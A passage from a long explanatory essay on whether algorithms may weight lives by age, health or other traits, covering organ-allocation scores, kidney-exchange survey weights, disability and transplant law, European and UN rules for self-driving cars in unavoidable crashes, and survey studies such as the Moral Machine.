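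Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who wrote to The Lancet, would help lead its implementation. But in July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the system in use.

The score uses age as evidence and is meant to increase life-years, but it counts only the first five years. That makes it a poor measure of the whole benefit of a transplant for young patients, who may gain many more years. The formula therefore favours older patients, even if nobody thought their lives more valuable.

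### Weights from a survey

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried direct weights in a simulation in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type. Two patient-donor pairs can swap kidneys if each donor matches the other pair's patient. Longer loops of pairs are also possible, and software searches for the combination that produces the most transplants.

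Several combinations of swaps often tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so one of the type B patients will go without a transplant, and ordinary software chooses which one arbitrarily.

The researchers first asked 100 online participants which features a kidney policy should and shouldn't consider. Eighty said it should consider age and ten said it shouldn't, although the question had used age as an example. Health problems that people can partly control came next, with 53 for and 5 against, followed by other health problems, with 44 for and 9 against. Far fewer participants wanted the policy to consider whether patients have dependants, and most rejected considering race.

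Another 289 people then chose between invented patients who differed in age, drinking and health. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs of eight patients. The researchers turned the answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring patient *i* to patient *j* is:

*pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

Here *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the two patients' weights.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Weight |
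|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

By this model, about 60% of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, since 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) is about 0.6. If the younger patient also had skin cancer, about two thirds would choose the older one.

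The researchers' program first ignored these weights and found the largest possible number of transplants. It then picked the combination with the highest total weight from those that reached this number. So it would never choose to save one high-ranked patient over two low-ranked ones.

Even so, the weights had a large effect. In 20 simulations of five years each, both programs found matches for about 62% of patients overall. The ordinary program treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the weighted one matched the top-ranked kind almost twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. The weights mostly hurt low-ranked patients who were already hard to match because they had blood type O or their donor had type AB. Low-ranked patients who were easy to match were matched about as often as under the ordinary program.

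The size of the weights hardly mattered, since the results were nearly the same when the researchers replaced them with numbers between 0.993 and 1 in the same order. Small differences in weight can therefore decide who gets a kidney if they break enough ties. They save no additional lives, because a lottery among the tied combinations would produce as many transplants in each round. Anyone who wants such weights has to argue that a 30-year-old or a light drinker has a stronger claim to the kidney.

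The survey can't provide that argument, because Freedman and colleagues didn't ask participants for their reasons. People who chose the younger patient may have been thinking of the years of life saved, or of giving everyone a fair chance at a normal lifespan. Those who rejected the drinker may have expected the transplant to fail, or may have wanted to punish the drinking. Freedman and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and advised against using their weights on real patients. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) later tested language models on similar choices. The models' answers reflected different priorities from people's and seldom expressed indecision.

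### Drinking, disability and the waiting list

MELD 3.0 and EPTS do not include drinking, but it can keep a patient off the waiting list. Britain is evaluating liver transplants for some people with severe alcohol-related hepatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the liver, and NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) added the evaluation to its selection policy in March. According to the British Liver Trust's *Liver transplantation for severe alcohol-related hepatitis. A UK initiative*, few patients will qualify, and doctors will turn some away for being too likely to start drinking again.

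This uses a habit to predict whether the transplant will succeed, not to punish the patient, but the prediction may be poor. The charity notes that these patients are usually too unwell for a full psychological assessment, so a judgement about someone's character could be mistaken for a prediction, as happened with church attendance in Seattle.

Disabled people have faced a similar barrier. In 1995 two Californian hospitals refused a heart and lung transplant to Sandra Jensen, a 35-year-old woman with Down syndrome, partly because they doubted that she could manage the follow-up treatment. One of them, Stanford, reversed its decision after a public campaign, and she had the operation in 1996. In 2012 the parents of Amelia Rivera, a three-year-old with a rare genetic condition, said that a doctor at a Philadelphia children's hospital had ruled out a kidney transplant because of her intellectual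 disability. The hospital later apologised, and she received a kidney from her mother.

Hospitals that refuse such patients usually say that a transplant recipient must take drugs every day for life, and that some people can't do this reliably. That can be a fair concern about a particular patient, but a diagnosis alone doesn't show that someone can't keep to the treatment. The National Council on Disability, which also opposed QALYs, concluded in 2019 that disabled people with adequate support generally can. It also found that a disability unrelated to the failing organ usually has little effect on whether a transplant succeeds.

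The Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 prohibit refusals based on disability alone, but they don't mention transplants. California passed a transplant law after the Jensen case, and more than 30 other states have followed. Most of these laws forbid hospitals to refuse a referral, an evaluation or a place on the waiting list solely because of a disability. Doctors may consider the disability if an individual examination shows it matters medically to the transplant, but they may not insist that patients manage their treatment alone if relatives or carers can help. The 2024 federal rule that restricted QALYs also prohibited denying treatment because of stereotypes or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less.

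These laws allow disability to count as evidence about a transplant's likely outcome, but not as a factor in itself. They can be hard to enforce, since a hospital rarely has to give a single reason for turning someone down, and a reason such as "unlikely to follow treatment" may hide a judgement about the patient's worth. A patient with a failing heart may also die before an ordinary lawsuit ends, so many of the state laws allow a court to hear the case quickly.

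## What do the rules for self-driving cars forbid, and can software obey them?

Organ formulas rank patients whose ages and test results are on file. A self-driving car has much less information about the people around it and only a fraction of a second to react, but its manufacturer can decide long beforehand what it should do. Germany and the European Union both prohibit software that weights lives by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. Their rules do not settle whether a car may hit one person to spare several. It is also not entirely clear whether the car may take into account an older pedestrian's higher risk of dying.

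### The German rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, including philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules. Rule 9, on unavoidable accidents, strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which means sacrificing one person to save others. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't, so a car may not save its passengers by driving into someone on the pavement.

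The second and third parts are hard to combine. A car programmed to reduce the number of injuries might swerve away from three people and hit one, which looks like offsetting. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) reports that the commission's members could not agree on a consistent explanation. In its report, the commission argued that if such programming lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in the interest even of those who later die, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. But the commission declined to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It left room for an exception when several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only limit how many it hits.

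Under Rule 8, no one can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission noted that a human driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully in Germany, but not necessarily culpably. Kirchmair traces the dilemma back to the lawyer Josef Kohler, who in 1915 imagined a driver who can't stop and can only choose whom to hit. Kohler thought the courts should certainly not punish him. But forgiving one driver afterwards is of little help to a programmer, who has to decide beforehand how thousands of cars will act.

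The commission's rules were only advice, but in 2021 parliament made some of them binding through section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, it must put human life above everything else, such as property. If it will endanger human life whatever it does, it must not apply any further weighting "on the basis of personal characteristics". Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims, but it didn't require cars to save the larger number either.

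A 2022 decree added what lawyers call the Mercedes rule. A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety before that of pedestrians. Under the decree, a car may not put protecting its occupants above protecting people outside it, though it doesn't have to put the people outside first.

### The European and UN rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for type approval, the official certification of a vehicle model before its maker can sell it. It covers fully automated vehicles that drive within a set area or along a set route, as well as cars that park themselves. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system may not weight people by personal characteristics or rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. The system should also take the vulnerability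 of road users into account. The regulation has no specific rule about the number of people at risk, only a general duty to minimise risks to occupants and other road users.

These clauses still apply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, but it mainly changed some definitions and added requirements for automated parking. The European rules have governed few cars so far, because manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year. The amendment is a step towards lifting that limit for cars that park themselves.

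An expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 non-binding recommendations in September 2020. Kirchmair notes that the group declined to give a solution for every dilemma and wanted the public to help find solutions. The group suggested that a car's behaviour in a crash could be acceptable if it followed from how the car distributed risk in ordinary traffic. It also recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where necessary to give them the same protection as other road users.

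In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards approved its first global rules for fully autonomous driving. They require such systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft of one text, which says that when a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. The clause doesn't define severity or mention personal characteristics, the number of victims or the passengers.

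Neither UN text binds manufacturers yet. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object to the regulation on type approval, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of those governments object. The other text, a global technical regulation, has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each country must bring it into national law or give notice that it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

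| Rule | Binding? | Personal characteristics | Number of victims | Passengers and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, Rule 9 (2017) | No | No distinctions | No offsetting, but programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved |
| EU expert group (2020) | No | Extra care around vulnerable road users | No fixed answer | Equal protection for all kinds of road user |
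| German Road Traffic Act (2021) and decree (2022) | Yes | No weighting | No specific rule | People outside not subordinated to passengers |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | No weighting | General duty to minimise risk | People outside not subordinated to passengers |
| UN rules (2026), clause on unavoidable collisions | Not yet | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The UN type-approval regulation belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's approvals. If European authorities accepted vehicles approved under the regulation without also applying the EU's own clauses, the ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics would lose much of its practical effect.

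American cities have had driverless taxis for years without any such ban. Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither federal law nor any state's law regulated these dilemmas. Arizona, for example, required a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its system failed, but didn't specify what the car should do if every option endangered someone.

### Five people or one

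Kirchmair thinks the German act is a poor model for other countries because it leaves out the most important question. Suppose a car that can't stop is heading for five people and could swerve into one. If the law prohibits swerving, five people die whom the car could have saved. If it requires swerving, the state shares responsibility for the death of the one. If it does neither, the manufacturer decides. Choosing at random would spare everyone that decision, but in 100 such crashes it would kill about 300 people, compared with 100 if the cars always swerved and 500 if they never did.

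German lawyers mostly reject swerving on the ground that human dignity forbids weighing life against life. The same reason appears in the triage order of 2021, and the Federal Constitutional Court had relied on it when it ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. Kirchmair considers the plane a misleading comparison, because shooting it down means deliberately killing everyone on board, whereas the options for a car usually carry different chances of hurting people. Road users also share the risks of traffic, and if they didn't know which group they would be in, they would prefer cars to protect the larger one. Kirchmair concludes that the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights may well favour protecting the larger group.

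This is the argument Taurek accepted for the islanders who share a ship, and it has the same weakness, because some road users can predict that the policy will work against them. The policy could lead a minibus with eight passengers to swerve into a lone pedestrian to avoid a lorry, and someone who always walks alone knows she will never be in the larger group. The passenger rules in the German decree and the EU regulation may not protect her, since the minibus would hit her because she is alone, not because she is outside it. Rule 9 would protect her if she counts as uninvolved in creating the risk, but it isn't law. A rule that counted only people outside the car would remove most of this problem, though a lone cyclist would still lose to a group of cyclists.

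### How the software chooses a path

A driving system uses cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to detect what is nearby. It then predicts where each person and vehicle could be over the next few seconds. A planner generates many candidate paths that differ in steering and speed, calculates a penalty for each and follows the path with the lowest penalty. The system starts again with new measurements within a fraction of a second. It does not usually contain a list of dilemmas with an answer to each.

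The engineer Maximilian Geisslinger and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published an open-source planner of this kind in 2023, in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. For each path, it estimates the risk to every person *i* as:

*Rᵢ* = *pᵢ* × *Hᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of a collision with that person and *Hᵢ* is the harm they could expect from it. The planner estimates harm from physical quantities such as the vehicles' masses, their speeds and the angle of impact. It then combines several aims. It tries to keep the total risk low, to protect whoever is worst off and to spread risk equally. It also considers who is responsible for the danger, and it sets a maximum risk that the car may impose on anyone. A simplified cost function for the first three aims would be:

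cost = *a* × (total risk) + *b* × (highest individual risk) + *c* × (differences in risk between people)

Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist as a car with only a driver in it approaches. The taxi can pass close to the cyclist or close to the oncoming car. If it passes close to the cyclist, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting her, and a collision would seriously injure her 60% of the time. That amounts to 60 seriously injured cyclists per 100 million such passes. A collision with the oncoming car would seriously injure each occupant 20% of the time. The table gives figures for both paths, invented for illustration.

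| Serious injuries per 100 million passes | Close to the cyclist | Close to the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 100 collisions × 0.6 = 60 | 20 collisions × 0.6 = 12 |
| Oncoming driver | 10 collisions × 0.2 = 2 | 150 collisions × 0.2 = 30 |
| Taxi passenger | 10 collisions × 0.2 = 2 | 150 collisions × 0.2 = 30 |
| **Total risk** | **64** | **72** |
| Highest individual risk | 60 | 30 |
| Differences between each pair, added up | 116 | 36 |

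A planner that only minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist, since 64 is less than 72. If all three aims count equally, the scores are 240 and 138, so the taxi moves towards the oncoming car. Neither version counts anyone's life for less, so both comply with the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. But they put different people in danger, and the German and European rules give no values for *a*, *b* and *c*, which determine the choice. Kirchmair similarly argues that a law meant for software has to contain numbers.

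Geisslinger and his colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The simulations show that engineers can turn such principles into working code, but not how well a car on a real street would estimate the probabilities.

### Do these choices ever come up?

Many engineers think the debate about dilemmas is a distraction. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, told The Guardian that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Braking in a straight line is predictable, while swerving can take the car towards something its sensors have detected less clearly. A car that drives carefully should also rarely have only bad options. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving partly agreed. In Rule 5 it asked manufacturers to prevent dilemmas from arising, and it acknowledged that no existing system could reliably compare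 the results of different crashes.

The safety record also supports the engineers. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Any rule about whom to hit in an unavoidable crash would save few lives by comparison.

But this objection applies only to crashes that are already unavoidable. Overtaking a cyclist is an ordinary event, and the taxi in the example will almost certainly hit nobody on either path. Over 100 million passes, however, driving closer to cyclists would seriously injure 48 more of them and spare 56 people in cars. Manufacturers make choices like this whenever they decide how much room a car should leave, how fast it should pass a parked van or how long it should wait at a crossing. They can't avoid these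 choices by programming the car to brake, because someone still has to decide how early it brakes and for whom.

The wording of the bans doesn't fit these ordinary choices well. The EU clause applies when there is an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life". A narrow reading covers only the last second before a crash, while a broad one also covers the taxi and the cyclist, because every available path carries some risk to somebody. Under the narrow reading, a manufacturer could comply with the clause and still give some people less room on the road every day.

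### When age makes an injury worse

Older people are more likely than younger adults to die from the same impact. In *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that a 70-year-old hit at 25 miles an hour faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35. Children are vulnerable partly because the front of a car can strike a small child's head or chest.

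Suppose the cyclist in the example is 75, and a collision would seriously injure her 80% of the time instead of 60%. Her risk rises to 80 if the taxi passes close to her and 16 if it doesn't. The totals become 84 and 76, so a planner that minimises total risk gives her more room. A planner that ignored her age would still calculate 64 and 72 and pass close to her. For every 100 million older cyclists, it would cause eight more serious injuries overall, and 64 more among the cyclists.

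A ban taken literally might require the second planner. The first uses age, so changing only the cyclist's age in a swap test would change its path. It also shifts risk onto the driver and the passenger because of her age, raising their risk from 2 to 30 each. But it counts every serious injury the same and uses age only to estimate how likely one is. This is like using age in triage as evidence about short-term survival rather than as a direct weight.

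Counting each survivor equally favours frail people on the road, because a collision is more likely to hurt them, whereas in intensive care triage it tends to work against them. So someone who objects to ranking patients by their chance of survival because it disadvantages disabled people need not object to the planner.

The EU regulation gives some support for allowing age to be used in this way, because its clause on vulnerability comes almost directly after the ban on weighting. But the ban is mandatory, while manufacturers only "should" take vulnerability into account, and "vulnerability" may refer to cyclists and pedestrians as a group rather than to older ones in particular. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's research centre's guidance for manufacturers and approval authorities, includes no guidance on the paragraph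 that contains both clauses. Guidance on the UN rules was still in draft in the autumn of 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

Traffic law makes a complete ban on using age hard to defend. Section 3 of Germany's road traffic regulations requires drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. The European Commission regulation requires automated vehicles to obey the traffic rules of the country they are in. If a car in Germany ignored whether a pedestrian was a child in order to follow an extreme reading of another part of the regulation, it would violate this requirement.

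American regulators expect similar care. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, the taxi braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and the child had only minor injuries. There was no dilemma in the last second, because the car could only brake. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough, including whether it should have been driving more slowly beforehand, given that it was near a school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were about.

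Slowing down for a child delays the passengers by a few seconds and doesn't put anyone else in danger. Steering is harder to justify. If a car must hit either a 75-year-old or a 30-year-old, a planner that minimises deaths will usually steer into the 30-year-old, because she is more likely to survive. She could fairly complain that the car hit her because of her age. The philosopher Patrick Lin gives a related example of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that minimises injury would hit the one with the helmet, and so penalise riders for protecting themselves.

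These cases also depend on guesswork. A camera can tell a small child from an adult more easily than it can tell a fit 70-year-old from a frail one, and a mistake would move risk onto someone for no benefit. That is a good reason to use age cautiously or only in broad categories, but not to assume that everyone has the body of an average adult.

Regulators already accept that this assumption is a problem inside the car. A 2019 University of Virginia study found that women wearing seat belts had 73% higher odds of serious injury than men in comparable frontal crashes. A UN working group on occupant protection wants vehicle rules that bring the risk of injury below a tolerable level for as many kinds of people as possible, according to its October 2026 minutes, published by GlobalAutoRegs. Designing a seat belt that also protects small women takes sex and size into account, but it needn't make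 anyone else less safe.

### People the car fails to see

A planner can only protect people whom the car has detected. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner leaves her out of its risk calculation and treats the space she occupies as empty. A late detection can be nearly as bad. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about seven metres in half a second. If braking hard would have stopped it just short of her, braking equally hard half a second later means it hits her at about 38 kilometres an hour.

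Pedestrian detectors miss some groups more often than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Xinyue Li and colleagues labelled thousands of pedestrians in street images by age, gender and skin tone, then tested eight detectors on the images. The clearest disparity was by age, with the proportion missed about 20% higher for children than for adults. At night, the detectors also performed differently for men and women. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) had found that detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin.

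Clothing can also affect whether a car detects a pedestrian. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported tests of automatic braking in three ordinary cars. Two hit a pedestrian dummy in more than 80% of runs, and reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing made the dummy harder for them to detect. The third car avoided the dummy in all but one run, which suggests better engineering can solve much of the problem.

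Disabled people may move in ways that the software hasn't been trained to predict. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design in Toronto, tested early models for self-driving cars with a simulation of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models drove into the simulated friend. Versions trained on more images of people in wheelchairs then did the same with greater confidence, because most wheelchair users in the images moved forwards.

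None of these results shows how often a driverless taxi misses a child. Li and colleagues tested detectors on camera images, while many driverless taxis also use lidar and radar, which don't depend on skin tone and work in the dark. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that its system detects most people in time. But that rate combines all pedestrians, so it could hide a higher risk for a small group such as wheelchair users.

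The official safety targets have the same limitation. The European Commission suggests an overall target of one death per ten million hours of driving, though Ciuffo and colleagues stress that manufacturers may choose another measure. A car could meet such a target and still be worse than a human driver at noticing children, if it was much better at noticing adults.

The EU regulation requires automated vehicles to detect wheelchair users, among others. The European Transport Safety Council objected to the draft because it didn't explicitly require tests with wheelchair users or riders of electric scooters. For cars that park themselves, the European Commission's 2026 amendment lets the manufacturer specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect, and the approval tests use an object of that size. The car must avoid every collision with people who cross its path, but the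 tests wouldn't cover a toddler smaller than the specified size.

A detection gap doesn't clearly break the ban on weighting, because nobody has assigned children a lower weight. But its effect resembles that of the accidental proxies in medical scores, and it may well matter more than any rule for choosing between victims. Engineers have to record the ages of the people in their test images to find the gap, and they may have to train the detector on more pictures of children to correct it. A manufacturer that avoided all data about personal characteristics would be less able to do either.

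### Software without visible weights

An inspector can read the cost function in Geisslinger's planner, so checking it for a forbidden weight is fairly easy. Some newer driving systems use neural networks that learn from recordings of human drivers and turn camera images into steering with few intermediate steps. These systems may have no separate harm estimate and no line of code that sets the value of a life.

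Such a system could learn habits that nobody would write into a formula. In a 2015 experiment at a crossing in Portland, Oregon, twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians without stopping as passed white ones, and the Black pedestrians waited 32% longer. The experiment used only six pedestrians, all men, and it doesn't show that any automated car has learned this behavior. But a network that closely imitated those drivers would also yield less readily to Black pedestrians, unless its developers noticed and corrected the problem.

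The new UN rules would leave much of this checking to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on audits of the company's safety management, monitoring after sale and a safety case, which is the manufacturer's evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. A company could include comparisons between groups of pedestrians in that argument. If it doesn't, an approval authority would need a reason to ask for them, and a ban on weighting is a weak reason when the software contains no identifiable weights for personal characteristics.

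## Do people want machines to count lives equally?

German and European law forbids self-driving cars from weighting lives by age or sex, but the largest survey on the subject seems to show that the public would prefer cars that do.

### Forty million forced choices

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Visitors had to click on one outcome and could not ask for a coin toss or say that age should make no difference.

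The program put together groups of one to five characters and also randomly varied whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. Averaged over the other features, visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. Since every choice spared one side or the other, this means visitors saved the young about 75% of the time.

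Only the preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups were comparably strong. Visitors also favoured women over men and higher-status people, such as executives, over lower-status people, such as the homeless. These effects were weaker but clear worldwide. Across countries, the gap ranged from roughly 0 to 30 points for women and from 20 to 50 points for higher status.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, than in the Southern one, which includes most of Latin America. The Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for women and physically fit people. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for high-status characters.

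*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces scores for four countries from the project's website. The scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest.

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
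| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0 means that Japanese visitors cared less about the number of lives than visitors from any other ranked country did, not that they were indifferent to it.

The visitors chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. That probably matters less than one might expect, because the main preferences kept the same direction and order when the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population. Older and younger visitors both favoured the young, and both men and women favoured women.

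Awad and colleagues concluded that the German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by age clashes with public opinion. They did not think governments had to follow public opinion, but they warned that a government that refuses to put children first will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the website's users had favored some lives over others because they had no option to treat them equally. They put simpler questions to 2,352 people in roughly representative samples from Britain and the United States. Half had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other half could also answer that cars should treat both equally.

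When people had to choose whom to save, their answers matched the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% saving women over men. But when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so for men and women, and about 80% did so for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In another study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on people's age, sex and status. Nearly 90% chose the first car.

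Awad and colleagues replied that equality had won partly because of how the answers were worded. The first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but it was still 92.6% on sex and 84.7% on status.

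The reply also included unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users. After their 13 decisions, these users could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and status, although the same users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. Most users still leaned towards the young on the age slider.

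Each slider started at a position the program had estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some users close to those choices. But the result for age was similar among users who moved that slider, so the starting position is unlikely to explain all of it. The two research teams therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. On sex, fitness and status, most people prefer equal treatment when given that option. The teams disagree mainly about age, where people's answers seem to depend on how the question is asked.

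### What a forced choice measures

A forced choice measures which person people would rather save, but not whether they want a machine to act on that preference. Suppose 100 people all want cars to ignore sex, but a website makes each of them choose between saving a man and saving a woman. If 75 save the woman, the estimated preference for women is 50 percentage points (75% minus 25%). The estimate would be the same if those 75 had wanted the law to prioritize women.

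Bigman and Gray's figures suggest that at least 85% of people would save women over men if forced to choose, yet would rather the car ignored sex. Only 2.1% of people rejected equal treatment of men and women when they could choose it. People were randomly assigned to answer with or without that option, so the two halves of the sample should be alike.

Awad and colleagues pointed out that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, for instance by always keeping the car on course. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. That is true, but it would have been hard for visitors to invent such a rule and stick to it while looking at pictures of children.

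The one advantage of forced choices is that they can show how much one consideration matters against another, for example by asking people whether to save one child or two pensioners. Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time, so their results can't show this.

### Who should get the kidney?

A similar experiment on transplants gave a more mixed result. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to choose between two kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. A group of 60 had to pick a patient, and another 62 could flip a coin instead. Each person answered 15 questions.

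| Answer | Forced to choose | Coin toss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The more popular patient | 83% | 62% |
| The other patient | 17% | 8% |
| Flip a coin | – | 30% |

On one question, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose a patient picked the same one, but 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin instead preferred to do so. The researchers also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can.

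Many people who flip a coin apparently have a preference but don't think it is a good enough reason to let the other patient die. When people were forced to choose, the more popular patients got 83% of the votes. They would have got about 77% if the people who flipped a coin had split evenly, so the result implies that about seven in ten of the coin tosses would have gone to the more popular patient.

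Some people choose a coin toss for reasons other than a belief in equality, though. McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations, including that the patients seem too similar or that both seem to deserve the kidney, and found that different explanations fitted different people. Some may not want to be responsible for the decision.

Even when they could choose a coin flip, people picked a patient in 70% of their answers. They tended to favour younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependants, much like respondents to the survey that Freedman and colleagues turned into weights. So people seem more willing to use personal characteristics when allocating kidneys than when deciding whom a car should spare. One reason may be that age helps predict how many years a patient will gain from a kidney, while a car's victims are not competing for a treatment. The preference for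 lighter drinkers is harder to explain this way, because participants were told that the operation almost always succeeds.

### The same question on another day

Surveys like these usually ask each question once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated some questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one question, the first patient would gain 10 years from the transplant, had waited five years and cared for an elderly relative. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours afterwards, but had waited only three years and was obese. Answers split 53% to 47%, and about one in seven differed from the person's own usual choice.

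On the controversial questions in two studies, between 10% and 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. The maximum possible is 50%, so 18% is a lot. When one patient had the clearly stronger case, people almost never changed their minds. Careless clicking explains little of the difference, since people in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

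A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found instability of 6% to 20% in their choices, again mostly on the harder questions. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent.

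Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they had worked out what mattered to them, a designer should use their later answers, but if they were tired, the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which is true from the choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

People's changing answers are a bigger problem for a machine that copies one person, such as a doctor, than for one that follows the whole public, where individual changes can cancel out. They still weaken any claim that a 53% majority has decided who should get the kidney.

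### Should the public decide?

The argument for following public preferences is partly about legitimacy, since self-driving cars impose risks on everybody and engineers and philosophers shouldn't set the rules alone. The practical argument is that people who reject a car's ethical rules may refuse to buy it or share the road with it, and would then lose any safety benefit it brings.

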